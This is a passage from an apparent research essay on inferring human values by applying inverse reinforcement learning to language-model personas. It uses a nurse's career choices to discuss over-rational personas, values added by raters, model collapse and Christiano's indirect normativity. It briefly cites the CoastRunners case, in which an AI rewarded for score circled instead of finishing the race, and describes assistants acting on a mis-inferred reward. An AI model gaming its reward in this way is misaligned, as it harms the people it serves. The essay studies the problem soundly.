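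ln(share choosing A ÷ share choosing B) = income weight × extra income in A + free-time weight × extra free time in A

The algorithm fits the two weights to the recorded shares. The researcher should then check the weights against pairs not used in the fit, including some that real nurses have answered. Because each job has fixed hours and pay, the algorithm does not need to estimate the outcome of each choice.

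In an invented example, two jobs differ only in pay, by $5,000 a year. People choose the better-paid job 62% of the time, and personas 95%. Another two jobs differ only in free time, by five hours a week. People choose the job with more free time 60% of the time, and personas 70%. The last column of the table adds a different set of personas, whose log-odds are all about six times those of people.

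| | People | Personas | Evenly overconfident personas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Choose $5,000 more | 62% | 95% | 95% |
| Choose five more free hours | 60% | 70% | 92% |
| Log-odds for the income | 0.49 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Log-odds for the free time | 0.41 | 0.85 | 2.44 |
| Free time relative to income | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Implied value of the five hours | $4,140 | $1,440 | $4,140 |

Dividing the log-odds for free time by the log-odds for income gives the trade-off between them. For people the ratio is 0.83, so five free hours a week are worth about 83% of $5,000, or $4,140 a year. For the first set of personas, the same hours are worth only $1,440, because these personas exaggerate the effect of income much more than the effect of free time. An assistant that relied on them would tell a nurse to refuse a job that paid $3,000 less and gave her five more free hours a week. By people's weights,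 taking the job would leave her better off by the equivalent of $1,140 a year.

The evenly overconfident personas are just as unrealistic about how often people choose the better-paid job, but the algorithm still infers the right price from their choices. Multiplying all the log-odds by the same number rescales both weights and leaves their ratio unchanged. Changing the model's temperature does this, so it cannot correct the first set of personas. If the researcher raised the temperature until only 62% of them chose the higher income, 54% would choose the extra free time, and the ratio would still be 0.29.

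Real models' errors seem to vary from one value to another. GPT-5.4's choices between life stories gave too much weight to longevity, while the weight they gave to hardship at work was too low or too high depending on whether the model reasoned first. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), citing earlier experiments, reports that models discount the future more steeply than people do but choose more consistently between gambles. Steep discounting could badly distort what an algorithm learns about careers. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, a reward ten years away counts about 60% as much as the same reward today, and with 0.90 it counts about 35% as much. If a simulated nurse discounts at 0.90 and the algorithm assumes 0.95, the algorithm will mistake her impatience for a dislike of teaching.

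### Many rewards fit the same choices

More realistic answers alone would not show what a nurse values, because different reward functions can lead to the same choice. At a discount factor of 0.95, a nurse who gets a reward of 1 from each of the next ten years on her ward has as much reason to stay as one who gets nothing until she reaches a senior post worth 13.4 after those ten years. Their choices would differ only if something changed, such as the hospital abolishing the senior post.

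Not knowing what a person believes creates the same difficulty. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives two examples. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf, but he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Miriam gets a flu vaccination, and an algorithm infers that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu.

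If people always chose what is best for them, enough observations in different circumstances could in principle settle cases like these. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem becomes much worse once people can choose badly. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns her rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases and lapses, and an observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

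Imagine an observer who knows exactly what a nurse would do in every situation, so that no further observation could add anything. At least three accounts still fit:

- She values the things she chooses and plans sensibly.
- She hates the things she chooses and plans perfectly badly, always picking what is worst by her own standards.
- She values nothing and follows a fixed list of actions.

Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science, does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation of the nurse's behaviour must contain enough to reproduce it, and the one in which she values nothing contains little else, so it is among the shortest. A sensible explanation also has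 to describe her biases and is probably longer. The explanation in which she hates what she chooses is about as long as the sensible one, because the program only has to reverse the sign of her rewards and the aim of her planner.

The result depends somewhat on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that a contrived language could give the sensible account the shortest program, though they argue that reasonable languages would not. Nobody would believe that a nurse hates everything she chooses, but rejecting that account requires what they call a normative assumption, a judgement about which choices count as mistakes. Observation alone cannot provide that judgement, whether the nurse is real or simulated.

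### The wrong theory of the chooser

In practice, researchers assume a theory of how people choose and hope it is close enough. In an essay on how inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong, Steinhardt and Evans describe how a small error in the theory can produce a large error in the inferred values.

In one simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One algorithm assumed that Alice chose the best option apart from some random noise. After she had put the task off for six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about it. When she finished on the final day, it attributed all her choices to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second algorithm allowed for the possibility that Alice gives extra weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

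An algorithm can make this kind of error and still predict choices accurately. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth, an algorithm that infers she enjoys boring work will predict her correctly 99% of the time. An algorithm that identifies the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily score lower. Selecting the algorithm with the more accurate predictions would then give a worse account of her values. Similarly, reasoning improved GPT-5.4's predictions but worsened its trade-offs.

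The calculation with the two pairs of jobs also depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes. Nobody has an obvious reason to prefer less money for the same work, so the 38% of people who chose the lower income presumably made a mistake. The softmax rule assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the mistake rates can be used to estimate the price of free time. Abdel Haq and colleagues instead assumed that people sometimes toss a coin, equally often whatever the stakes. Under that assumption, the answers show only that people tossed a coin about 76% of the time in one pair and 80% in the other, not what free time is worth. A better question would offer the extra money in one job and the extra free time in the other, then vary the money until people split evenly. The resulting price would depend much less on the assumption about mistakes.

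Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found this ambiguity in real data. They gave the same gambles to 20 language models and 360 Americans, then fitted two versions of prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose under risk. The first version allowed choices to be more erratic for losses than for gains. It put the attitude to risk of both people and GPT-5.1 at 0.87, where 1 is neutral and values near 0 mean extreme caution. In this version, the main difference between them was that people chose almost at random when they faced losses. The standard version put people at 0.04. Both versions fitted the choices about equally well, so the data leave open whether people have much the same attitude to risk as GPT-5.1 but choose erratically, or are far more cautious. Ge and colleagues prefer the first version on technical grounds and advise against treating either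 set of numbers as precise.

### Asking again with one thing changed

Researchers can seldom test such explanations using records of real lives. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that an algorithm limited to a fixed set of records cannot explore behaviour missing from them.

With a simulated nurse, the researcher can abolish the senior post, keep everything else the same and ask again. If the nurse now leaves, she was staying for the promotion. Similarly, if Ben puts the can back when he learns that it contains anchovies, he wanted tuna. If Miriam loses interest in the vaccine once she is immune to flu, she valued it only as protection. Jobs with higher pay usually demand longer hours, so it is hard to separate the effects of pay and hours in real records, but a researcher can offer a persona high pay with short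 hours. She can also vary one salary in steps of $500 until the persona's choice changes.

This ability to change one belief, option or price at a time is the main advantage of simulated demonstrators over real ones. It can rule out many of the reward functions that a single record leaves open. But it narrows the search toward the reward function that best describes the model's answers, not people's. With 100 answers to the question about free time, the estimate of the personas' log-odds would be 0.85, give or take 0.22. With 10,000 answers, the margin would shrink to 0.02, and the human figure of 0.41 would lie far outside it.

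The model may also respond to a change for different reasons than people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Some prompts presented the purchase as an indulgence, such as a treat after a small reward, and others presented it as practical. All the models chose the premium version more often when the prompt presented the purchase as an indulgence, as people do, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose it.

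Sun and colleagues were testing a theory, consistent with earlier studies of shoppers, that an indulgent setting makes people care less about price and more about quality. They varied prices and descriptions to see whether this held for the ten models whose answer probabilities they could examine. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes, and 12% showed the opposite of both. The models' choices still depended on price. With quality fixed, doubling the price of the premium version relative to the standard one reduced its share by 15 percentage points on average. An algorithm could therefore measure quite precisely the weight the models give to price and quality in each setting, and still be wrong about how the setting changes the weight people give to them.

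Armstrong has also proposed asking real people hypothetical questions, which he calls one-step hypotheticals. The person considers a brief scenario, perhaps one she has never thought about, and her immediate answer counts as evidence of what she prefers. The question has to be brief because a long series of scenarios and arguments could lead her to values she would not otherwise have held. Such questions can reveal preferences that a person's behaviour has never shown. De Font-Reaulx observes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to act on that preference.

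A persona can answer thousands of one-step hypotheticals, more than any nurse would have time for. But the method relies on the person's own reaction, and a persona provides only a prediction of that reaction. The rule about keeping questions short would still be useful in a simulation, because a researcher who keeps adding details and arguments can push a persona towards almost any answer.

### Personas that choose too sensibly

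One well-documented difference between simulated and human choices is that the simulated ones are too rational. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 choices between two gambles, each made by at least 15 people. The study counted the gamble with the higher expected value, the average payoff over many plays, as the rational choice. The researchers asked five models to predict what a person would choose, and four of them to choose for themselves.

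When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated with the benchmark at 0.94, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. The predictions correlated with the actual choices at 0.61. When GPT-4o was told to choose for itself, its choices correlated with the benchmark at 0.90. In a sample of 1,000 problems, reasoning also made models give the same answer to each problem every time, even at a temperature meant to produce variety. Adding demographic profiles to the prompts did not change the findings, but asking GPT-4o what monkeys would do brought its predictions closer to human choices.

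Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but no closer to people's choices. The best predictions, from GPT-4 Turbo, had a correlation of 0.60 with those choices. They were consistent with weighing probabilities correctly in some problems and ignoring them in others.

Liu and colleagues also gave models an older experiment in which people watched someone choose between groups of sweets and judged how much that person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's judgements correlated with people's at 0.97. Psychologists had already found that people expect others to be more rational than they really are, and the models' judgements seem to reflect the same assumption. A researcher who checks whether a persona's choices look human may therefore approve choices that are more rational than the ones people actually make.

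Those models date from 2024, but later ones also tend to maximise expected value. Ge and colleagues found that the choices of three leading reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser. The correlation for people was 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people don't maximise expected value. No leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. Comparisons between open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 99.2% of gambles that were worth more on average than a sure amount and 2.6% of those worth less. Both studies measured models' own choices, while Liu and colleagues also tested how models predict people will choose.

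Other results are more mixed. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to preference questions, while large advanced models often gave rational answers to belief questions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that simulated participants in business experiments came closer than people, on average, to the best decision. In one forecasting task, however, they reacted less than people to new information in both stable and unstable conditions. People already reacted too little in the unstable conditions.

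Telling a model how someone feels can replace excessive rationality with equally unrealistic behavior. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, followed expected value closely and showed little loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it refused every gamble. Frightened people are more cautious too, but they still accept a good enough offer. The researchers could no longer estimate the model's loss aversion because no offer changed its answer. A persona of a nurse who is frightened about money might likewise refuse every risky career move.

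One advantage of over-rational personas is that they can reveal values that a person's mistakes obscure. If a simulated Alice cared about her task and finished it on the first day, an algorithm would immediately infer that she cared, which the real Alice's delays made hard to see. But not every departure from the rational choice is a mistake. A nurse might turn down agency work with equal chances of $34,000 and $70,000 for a permanent post at $50,000, giving up $2,000 a year on average. She may have misjudged the odds, or she may want to know that she can pay the rent. A persona that maximises expected income would take the agency work, and the algorithm would infer that she places no value on security. Someone has to judge whether her caution is a mistake or a value, and Mindermann and Armstrong's argument implies that her choices alone cannot settle this.

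### Existing work on models' choices

Researchers have applied IRL to language models mainly to find out what the models' training rewards. *Learning from Failures* (2025) treats each response to a prompt as a single choice and fits a reward function that scores preferred responses above rejected ones. It concentrates on pairs that the inferred reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, because these are often the most informative. It also notes that many reward functions can explain the same pairs. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) takes a related approach, using psychologists' models of human decisions to interpret the trade-offs language models make.

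Researchers have also inferred values from the choices of simpler simulated agents. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) tested their method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. The algorithm had to learn what each value meant in that setting and how heavily each agent weighed it. The drivers' weights were harder to learn because the values were correlated. The link between pay and long hours would cause the same problem for career choices.

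None of these studies concerns life choices, and no published work appears to have applied IRL to language models' decisions about careers, marriage or medical treatment. Abdel Haq and colleagues came closest by studying GPT-5.4's choices between finished lives, but the model never had to make a series of decisions without knowing their outcomes.

### Acting on a slightly wrong reward

A system that acts on a wrongly inferred reward can do a person great harm. Mindermann and Armstrong measure this harm as regret, the difference between the best result available under the person's true reward and the result she gets. They cite a proof that if nothing limits what the true reward could be, any way the system acts will have at least half the worst possible regret under some reward. Reasonable assumptions about people rule out most such cases, and a small error in a price often does little harm.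 An algorithm that valued five free hours at $4,000 instead of $4,140 would misjudge only offers between those two figures and lose the nurse at most $140 each time.

Using the personas' price of $1,440 would do much more damage. Suppose an employer will pay a nurse $2,000 a year for every five hours a week she gives up, and she has 20 hours to spare. An assistant using the personas' price would sell all 20 for $8,000. By its own estimate she would gain $2,240 a year, but by people's weights she would lose the equivalent of $8,560. The true loss would probably be larger, because a constant price doesn't account for free hours becoming more valuable as she has fewer left.

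An inferred reward can also leave out something important, just as a reward chosen by designers can. Mindermann and Armstrong mention the well-known case of an AI system that was rewarded for its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It found that it could get a high score by crashing round in circles, and it never finished the course. Similarly, if the pairs of jobs never mentioned the nurse's parents, an assistant relying on the inferred reward would give up her evenings with them for any increase in pay.

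Errors in the reward matter more when the search is wider. If ten vacancies were equally good for the nurse, and the errors in the assistant's valuations were independent with a standard deviation of $2,000, the vacancy it ranked highest would be overvalued by about $3,000 on average. With 1,000 vacancies, the average overvaluation would be about $6,500.

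## Is it circular to learn human values from a model trained on human text?

A language model learns about people from what people have written, so an algorithm that infers values from the model's choices is learning about people at second hand. The procedure looks circular, but that complaint can mean four different things:

- The model adds no evidence about people beyond what its training text already contained.
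- It may have read the published results that researchers use to test it.
- Its answers carry values that its developers and raters put there.
- Its answers may end up in the training text of later models, which would then learn about people from a machine.

A simulation can suffer from any one of these problems without the others, and the remedies differ.

### Can processing add evidence?

A theorem from information theory, the mathematics of communication, makes the complaint about missing evidence exact. Let V stand for what people value, T for the text they write, M for the model trained on that text, and S for the simulated choices:

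V → T → M → S

The arrows mean that each item depends on people's values only through the item before it. The mutual information I(V; T) measures, in bits, how much the text reduces a reader's uncertainty about the values. The data-processing inequality then states:

I(V; S) ≤ I(V; M) ≤ I(V; T)

Simulated choices cannot contain more information about people's values than the text does, however the model processes it. Suppose a nurse is equally likely to prefer staying near her parents or moving away, so learning her preference gives one bit of information. If her online posts indicate her actual preference 80% of the time, they carry 0.28 bits. A model that reads the posts correctly 90% of the time would match her preference 74% of the time, and its answer would carry 0.17 bits. Asking the model again may recover some of the lost information, but the total cannot exceed the 0.28 bits in the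 posts.

Text can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose 60% of nurses believe that a grown child should stay near ageing parents, while the other 40% disagree but write about it half as often. For every 60 posts in favour there are 20 against, so the text shows 75% support. A model that learned this text perfectly would give the majority view 75% of the time. With a million simulated answers, the standard error, or typical sampling error, would be only √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000,000), or about 0.04 percentage points, but the estimate would still be 15 points too high. Under the softmax rule, an algorithm would infer a preference of ln(75/25), or 1.10 units of noise, when the true figure is ln(60/40), or 0.41.

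A researcher who knew that the dissenters write half as often could count each of their posts twice and get back to 60%. But she could not learn this from the posts themselves, because a profession in which 75% held the view and everyone wrote equally often would produce the same text.

### What a model can add

The inequality limits what a reader could learn by extracting everything the text contains, but no researcher can read millions of posts about night shifts, house prices and fathers who have had a fall. A model adds no evidence, but it can still be useful because it makes this scattered evidence usable, although that does not correct the 15-point error.

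Pooling posts helps for a similar reason. One post about leaving a ward is weak evidence of what nurses want, because its writer may have had a bad week. Across 10,000 posts, good and bad weeks largely cancel out. But the dissenters' reluctance to write does not cancel out, because it always skews the total in the same direction.

Neither reply uses evidence from outside the text. A researcher can add such evidence by treating the model's answer as a prior, a starting estimate that she revises as real data arrive. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) also describes a pretrained language model as a prior, which further training combines with evidence about what people prefer.

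Suppose the researcher gives the model's 75% the same weight as 20 real answers, 15 in favour and five against. She then asks 100 nurses, and 60 are in favour. The combined estimate is 75 out of 120, or 62.5%, which is much closer to the truth. If she had counted a million simulated answers as a million real ones, her 100 nurses would have moved the estimate only from 75% to 74.9985%. A prior is therefore useful only if new data can outweigh it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses how to validate simulated answers as evidence about behaviour. One approach is to correct them statistically with human data.

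Answers from real people directly address the complaint about missing evidence, because they inform the estimate independently of the training text. They also help correct for values that raters have added, since they bring the estimate closer to people's own values whatever the source of the error.

A fresh interview does the same for one person. If J is an interview with the nurse and V now stands for her own values, the limit becomes:

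I(V; S) ≤ I(V; M, J)

When the model is given an interview with a nurse, its simulated choices can reflect anything that the model and the interview together reveal about her. Interviews made Park and colleagues' digital twins more accurate on survey questions. Those transcripts weren't in any model's training data, so memorization of them can't explain the gain. But an instruction-tuned model still interprets the interview, and may treat the nurse's irritation with her father as something she would want to overcome.

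### Tests the model has already read

If a model has memorised the results it is tested on, its score is weaker evidence that it simulates people well, even if it does. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 published findings. It gets 60 right because it has memorised them, and it correctly predicts 22 of the other 40 (55%), so it scores 82%. But simulation is only useful for studies that nobody has run, and on those the model should be right about 55% of the time.

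Neither pooling nor usability solves this problem, because a model can get the same score by understanding people or by having seen the results. Researchers need results that the model cannot have seen, so Abdel Haq and colleagues ran their life-story test before publishing any human answers. Schröder and colleagues instead reworded familiar scenarios, which sharply reduced the models' agreement with people.

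Once the human answers to a test of this kind are public, developers may include them in the next model's training text, so researchers need new answers from people to test that model. Human data is therefore necessary even for a simulation that has passed every test so far.

### Values that developers and raters add

Instruction tuning adds another step between human values and simulated choices, because it favours answers that raters approve of.

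The raters are increasingly models. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind. Developers write a short list of principles, called the constitution. The model answers a request that might lead to harm, criticises its answer in light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and a model chooses the one in each pair that better follows a principle. The developers train a scoring model on these choices, then use reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards answers with high scores.

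People wrote the principles, but nobody had to label individual answers as harmful. Two of the researchers' motives were to avoid collecting new human labels every time they changed the objective and to make the governing principles easier to inspect.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's 2023 list drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude uses this document to write practice conversations, produce answers that fit the document's values, and rank possible answers, all of which can help train later versions of Claude. In the constitution, Anthropic hopes that developers can help models "embody the best in humanity". That is a reasonable aim for an assistant, but a poor one for a model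 standing in for an exhausted nurse who is deciding whether to report her friend.

The size of the distortion follows from the mathematics of the training. In a common form of reinforcement learning from ratings, the model earns a reward r(x) for an answer x and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. Korbak shows that this is a form of Bayesian inference. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of an answer is:

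π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) ÷ Z

Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, which would remove all variety from a simulated population.

For a choice between two answers, A and B, the formula reduces to a sum:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (r(A) − r(B))/λ

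IRL treats the log-odds of the nurse's choice as her preference. Suppose the base model gives a 30% chance that she reports her friend, which is log-odds of −0.85, and training on raters' judgments raises this to 80%, or 1.39. IRL would infer that she clearly prefers to report. But the text contributed −0.85 to that figure and the raters contributed 2.23, so the algorithm has learned the raters' reward function and attributed it to the nurse.

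Actual training only approximates this optimum and usually has several stages. Still, a researcher with both the base and the further-trained version of a model can use the sum to correct for the training, by measuring the difference between the versions and subtracting it, or can simply use the base version. Binz and colleagues found that further training made models less human-like in every area of psychology they examined, which favours the base version for simulation, but developers of the leading commercial models seldom release one.

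Raters may also influence a base model. Korbak also tried adding human preferences during the first stage of training. The simplest method was to label passages of internet text with a score for how acceptable they were, and train the model to imitate text with a given score. This generally worked better than adding preferences only at the end, which is useful for anyone building an assistant. But if developers adopt the method, researchers will have no earlier version without those preferences to compare with.

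Using IRL on such models raises a more general difficulty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that IRL and training on human feedback both assume that a reward function describes people's preferences well. If researchers train a model to maximise a reward, they learn little about people by finding that a reward function explains its choices. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, make the same point about reports that large models behave as if they were maximising a coherent utility function, and ask whether this should surprise anyone, given how developers train the models.

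A review of 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values found a trend toward "alignment without humans". Some researchers regarded people as too slow, expensive or unreliable to consult about their own preferences, and used model-generated ratings or simulated people instead. If the simulated people come from models that other models have rated, researchers can complete a project without asking anyone what they value.

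### When models learn from models

Simulated answers can end up in training text. Developers such as Anthropic add some on purpose. Others get in unnoticed when people post a model's answers online or use a model to fill in a survey.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. After several rounds, the models were worse at predicting real text and produced some sentences that the first model would hardly ever have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-round model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

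Rare views are the first to disappear under repeated sampling. In a hypothetical survey of 100 nurses, one wants to leave for a monastery. If each new round draws 100 answers at random, with replacement, from the round before, her view has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a more than 80% chance of vanishing within ten. Once it vanishes, later rounds can't bring it back. An algorithm trained on the tenth round would probably infer that no nurse has ever wanted to leave for a monastery.

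The researchers called this process model collapse, and they found that the decline was minor when each new model also trained on 10% of the original articles. Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined a more realistic case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), in which new synthetic data is added to the old data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when the data was replaced each round, but it never exceeded about 1.64 times its starting value when the data accumulated. Experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

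Synthetic data can still cause problems when it is mixed with real data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data, such as 1%, can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The result comes mainly from simplified models and assumes that nobody selects the synthetic data for quality. Developers do select it, so current assistants are unlikely to start producing nonsense.

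Selection creates a different problem for simulated demonstrators. A filter that keeps thoughtful, well-written answers preserves the quality of the text but removes the nurse who gives a foolish reason for staying. This loss would be hard to notice, because the usual tests of a model give high scores to the kind of answers that the filter keeps. Two models may also agree about nurses because one learned from the other, in which case the second model adds no independent evidence.

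### A simulated person as the definition of what is good

All of these complaints assume that there are real values for the simulation to match. One proposal in AI safety instead uses a simulation to define the goal of a powerful AI system. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify this goal precisely, without listing what people value. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a way to work out what is good instead of stating the answer. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function, U(w), which is how good I would judge the world w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

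Christiano's version starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain, fitted to recordings of it. The definition places this simulated person in an imaginary environment with an unlimited computer, where she can think for centuries, run experiments and create colleagues. At the end, the process outputs a number, which the AI system tries to make as high as possible. The system only has to reason about the result, without ever running the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this to how a mathematician can reason about how many primes lie below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ without counting them.

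Christiano claimed that this was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

The definition is not circular, because the procedure fixes the answer whether or not anyone knows it. It would become circular if the simulated person's conclusions were the only evidence that she was a faithful copy. The data-processing inequality also applies to her. Even if she thinks for centuries, she can work out only what follows from the recordings and whatever else went into the simulation, not facts about the real person that they left out.

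Building the copy also requires judgements that cannot be checked using its conclusions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of whether to include hunger in the model. Hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, but people who have never been hungry may find it harder to sympathise with those who are. Each such decision would look like a technical detail but might change the verdict several hundred simulated years later.

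Readers raised further problems in the discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a post introducing the proposal to the LessWrong forum. One feared that a person shut away for the rest of her life to answer a moral question would become resentful or ill, and might give a wrong answer out of spite. Someone replied that she could make her surroundings pleasant and create company, but admitted that her values might change in other ways. For example, she might start to care more about hypothetical people once she realised that she was hypothetical. Another reader worried that if her values were partly selfish, she would direct the AI system to serve the simulated people instead of the living ones.

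One commenter showed that a definition can contain all the necessary information and still be useless. In the commenter's example, the designers replace the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the recordings but can't feasibly be used to recover them. The definition still picks out the same person and conclusions, but an AI system reading it could not work out that she would object to torture.

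An independent check should start with whether the simulated person can predict things about the real one that her builders did not use, such as her answers and choices in the following year. That would test the copy, but not the conclusions it reaches after centuries of reflection. A researcher could test a short stretch of reflection by recording what a simulated nurse concludes after a month of facts and arguments, then giving the real nurse the same month. If the two agreed, and agreed again after a year, the simulation would deserve more trust, but nobody can repeat the test over a century. Another language model that had learned from the same text could not be an independent judge.

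Some critics would rather not depend on the copy at all. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano's proposal leaves the hard work to simulated people, and argues that researchers should instead study how human decisions work and how people would want to improve them. A commenter in *Human minds are fragile* recommends using a description of a mind only to point towards a goal such as doing what people want, and then, "when the time comes, ask people". This makes small errors in the description less dangerous because a living person can still correct them, but it doesn't help when a patient can no longer speak.

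### What people value and what they write

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is attractive because it infers people's values from what they do rather than what they say. People flatter themselves, forget and follow convention when they describe their values. A persona's choice looks like an action, but the model predicted it largely from text, which mostly records what people say. An algorithm that treats the choice as behaviour therefore still relies largely on people's statements.

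Not all of the text is self-flattering. Anonymous posts include confessions that people wouldn't make to an interviewer, and people often describe what they did as well as what they approve of. Fine-tuning on experiments or life records adds evidence of actual behaviour. But people probably write more about a dramatic resignation than about another quiet year in the same job, and a model cannot reliably estimate how many quiet years are missing from its training text.

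Whether text records values depends on what values are. Smart and colleagues judged that 79% of the papers they reviewed neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a substitute. These judgements were partly subjective, since pairs of reviewers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that preferences are not enough and proposes that values are mental representations that encode the brain's estimates of what is rewarding. On that account, a person's values affect both her words and her actions, and either can mislead. A nurse may post every week that her parents come first, then take a job four hours away because she needs the money. Her posts and her move are both evidence of what she values, but a model trained only on the posts would have no information about the move.

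## How much real human data is still needed?

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of nurses would take a job four hours from their parents. She can generate answers from 10,000 model personas in an afternoon, but finding 200 real nurses takes weeks. How many real nurses she still needs depends on how she combines the two sets of answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska, Sun and Shaw) distinguishes two ways of using simulated answers.

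### Checking once or correcting every time

In the first approach, heuristic validation, the researcher compares simulated and real answers on questions where she has both. If they match well, she uses simulated answers alone on related questions. For example, if personas answer questions about changing wards as nurses do, she might then ask the personas, instead of nurses, about retraining.

Hullman and colleagues argue that a good match of this kind doesn't guarantee a good match on the next question. Drawing on work in econometrics, they give two conditions that would make the substitution safe. First, the model's training data must not include any of the questions the researcher wants to generalise to, which is hard to establish when developers keep that data private. Second, the model's errors must be unrelated to anything she is studying. Suppose a model overstates younger nurses' willingness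 to move by 10 points and understates older nurses' by 10. If the two groups are the same size, the overall share is correct, but the gap between the age groups is off by 20 points. In a simulation they cite, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate about 30% off, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such errors, the researcher would have to collect the human answers that the model was meant to replace.

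One version of the check does come with a guarantee. The researcher could list 2,000 pairs of jobs that combine different levels of pay, hours and distance, pick 100 pairs at random, and put those to real nurses. The model's accuracy on the 100 pairs then estimates its accuracy on the whole list, with a known margin of error, even if the model has memorised some of the pairs. The guarantee covers only accuracy on that list, so the trade-offs inferred from the model's answers could still be wrong.

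The second approach, statistical calibration, uses human answers to the question at hand. A sample of people answer it, the model answers for the same people, and researchers use the differences to correct the model's other answers. The method allows for a badly biased model, but it assumes that the sampled people and the personas represent the same population, that the model has not trained on these people's answers, and that the sample is large enough to estimate the model's error. Under those assumptions, the estimate approaches the true human figure as the sample grows, and its confidence intervals contain that figure about as often as they should, although any single small sample can still mislead by chance.

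### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known method of calibration is prediction-powered inference. It averages the model's answers over many cases, then adds the average difference between human and model answers in a smaller sample:

estimate = λ × (average model answer for N personas) + average of (human answer − λ × model answer) for n people

The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the model, to 1, which uses its answers in full.

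In an invented example, the researcher has descriptions of 10,000 nurses, and the model predicts that 70% of them would take the distant job. She also asks 200 other nurses from the same population, and 40% say yes, while the model predicted 72% for this group. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 70 + (40 − 72), or 38%, which corrects for the model's large bias.

The estimate differs from the plain human figure of 40% because the model predicted slightly more willingness to move among the 200 nurses (72%) than among the 10,000 (70%). The sample may therefore contain a few too many nurses who are inclined to move, and the formula adjusts for that. All the extra precision comes from this adjustment, which works only if the model's predictions distinguish nurses who are more inclined to move from those who are less inclined.

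How far to trust the adjustment depends on ρ, the correlation between each person's answer and the model's answer for that person. The best weight is:

λ = ρ × (spread of human answers ÷ spread of model answers) ÷ (1 + n/N)

If ρ is 0.36, the best weight for the nurses is about 0.38. The last column of the table shows how many nurses the researcher would have to ask to get an equally precise estimate without a model.

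| Weight on the model | Estimate | What the 200 nurses are worth |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40.0% | 200 |
| 0.38 | 39.2% | 229 |
| 1 | 38.0% | 164 |

Giving the model's predictions full weight makes the estimate less precise than ignoring them, because the model's errors add more noise than the predictions remove.

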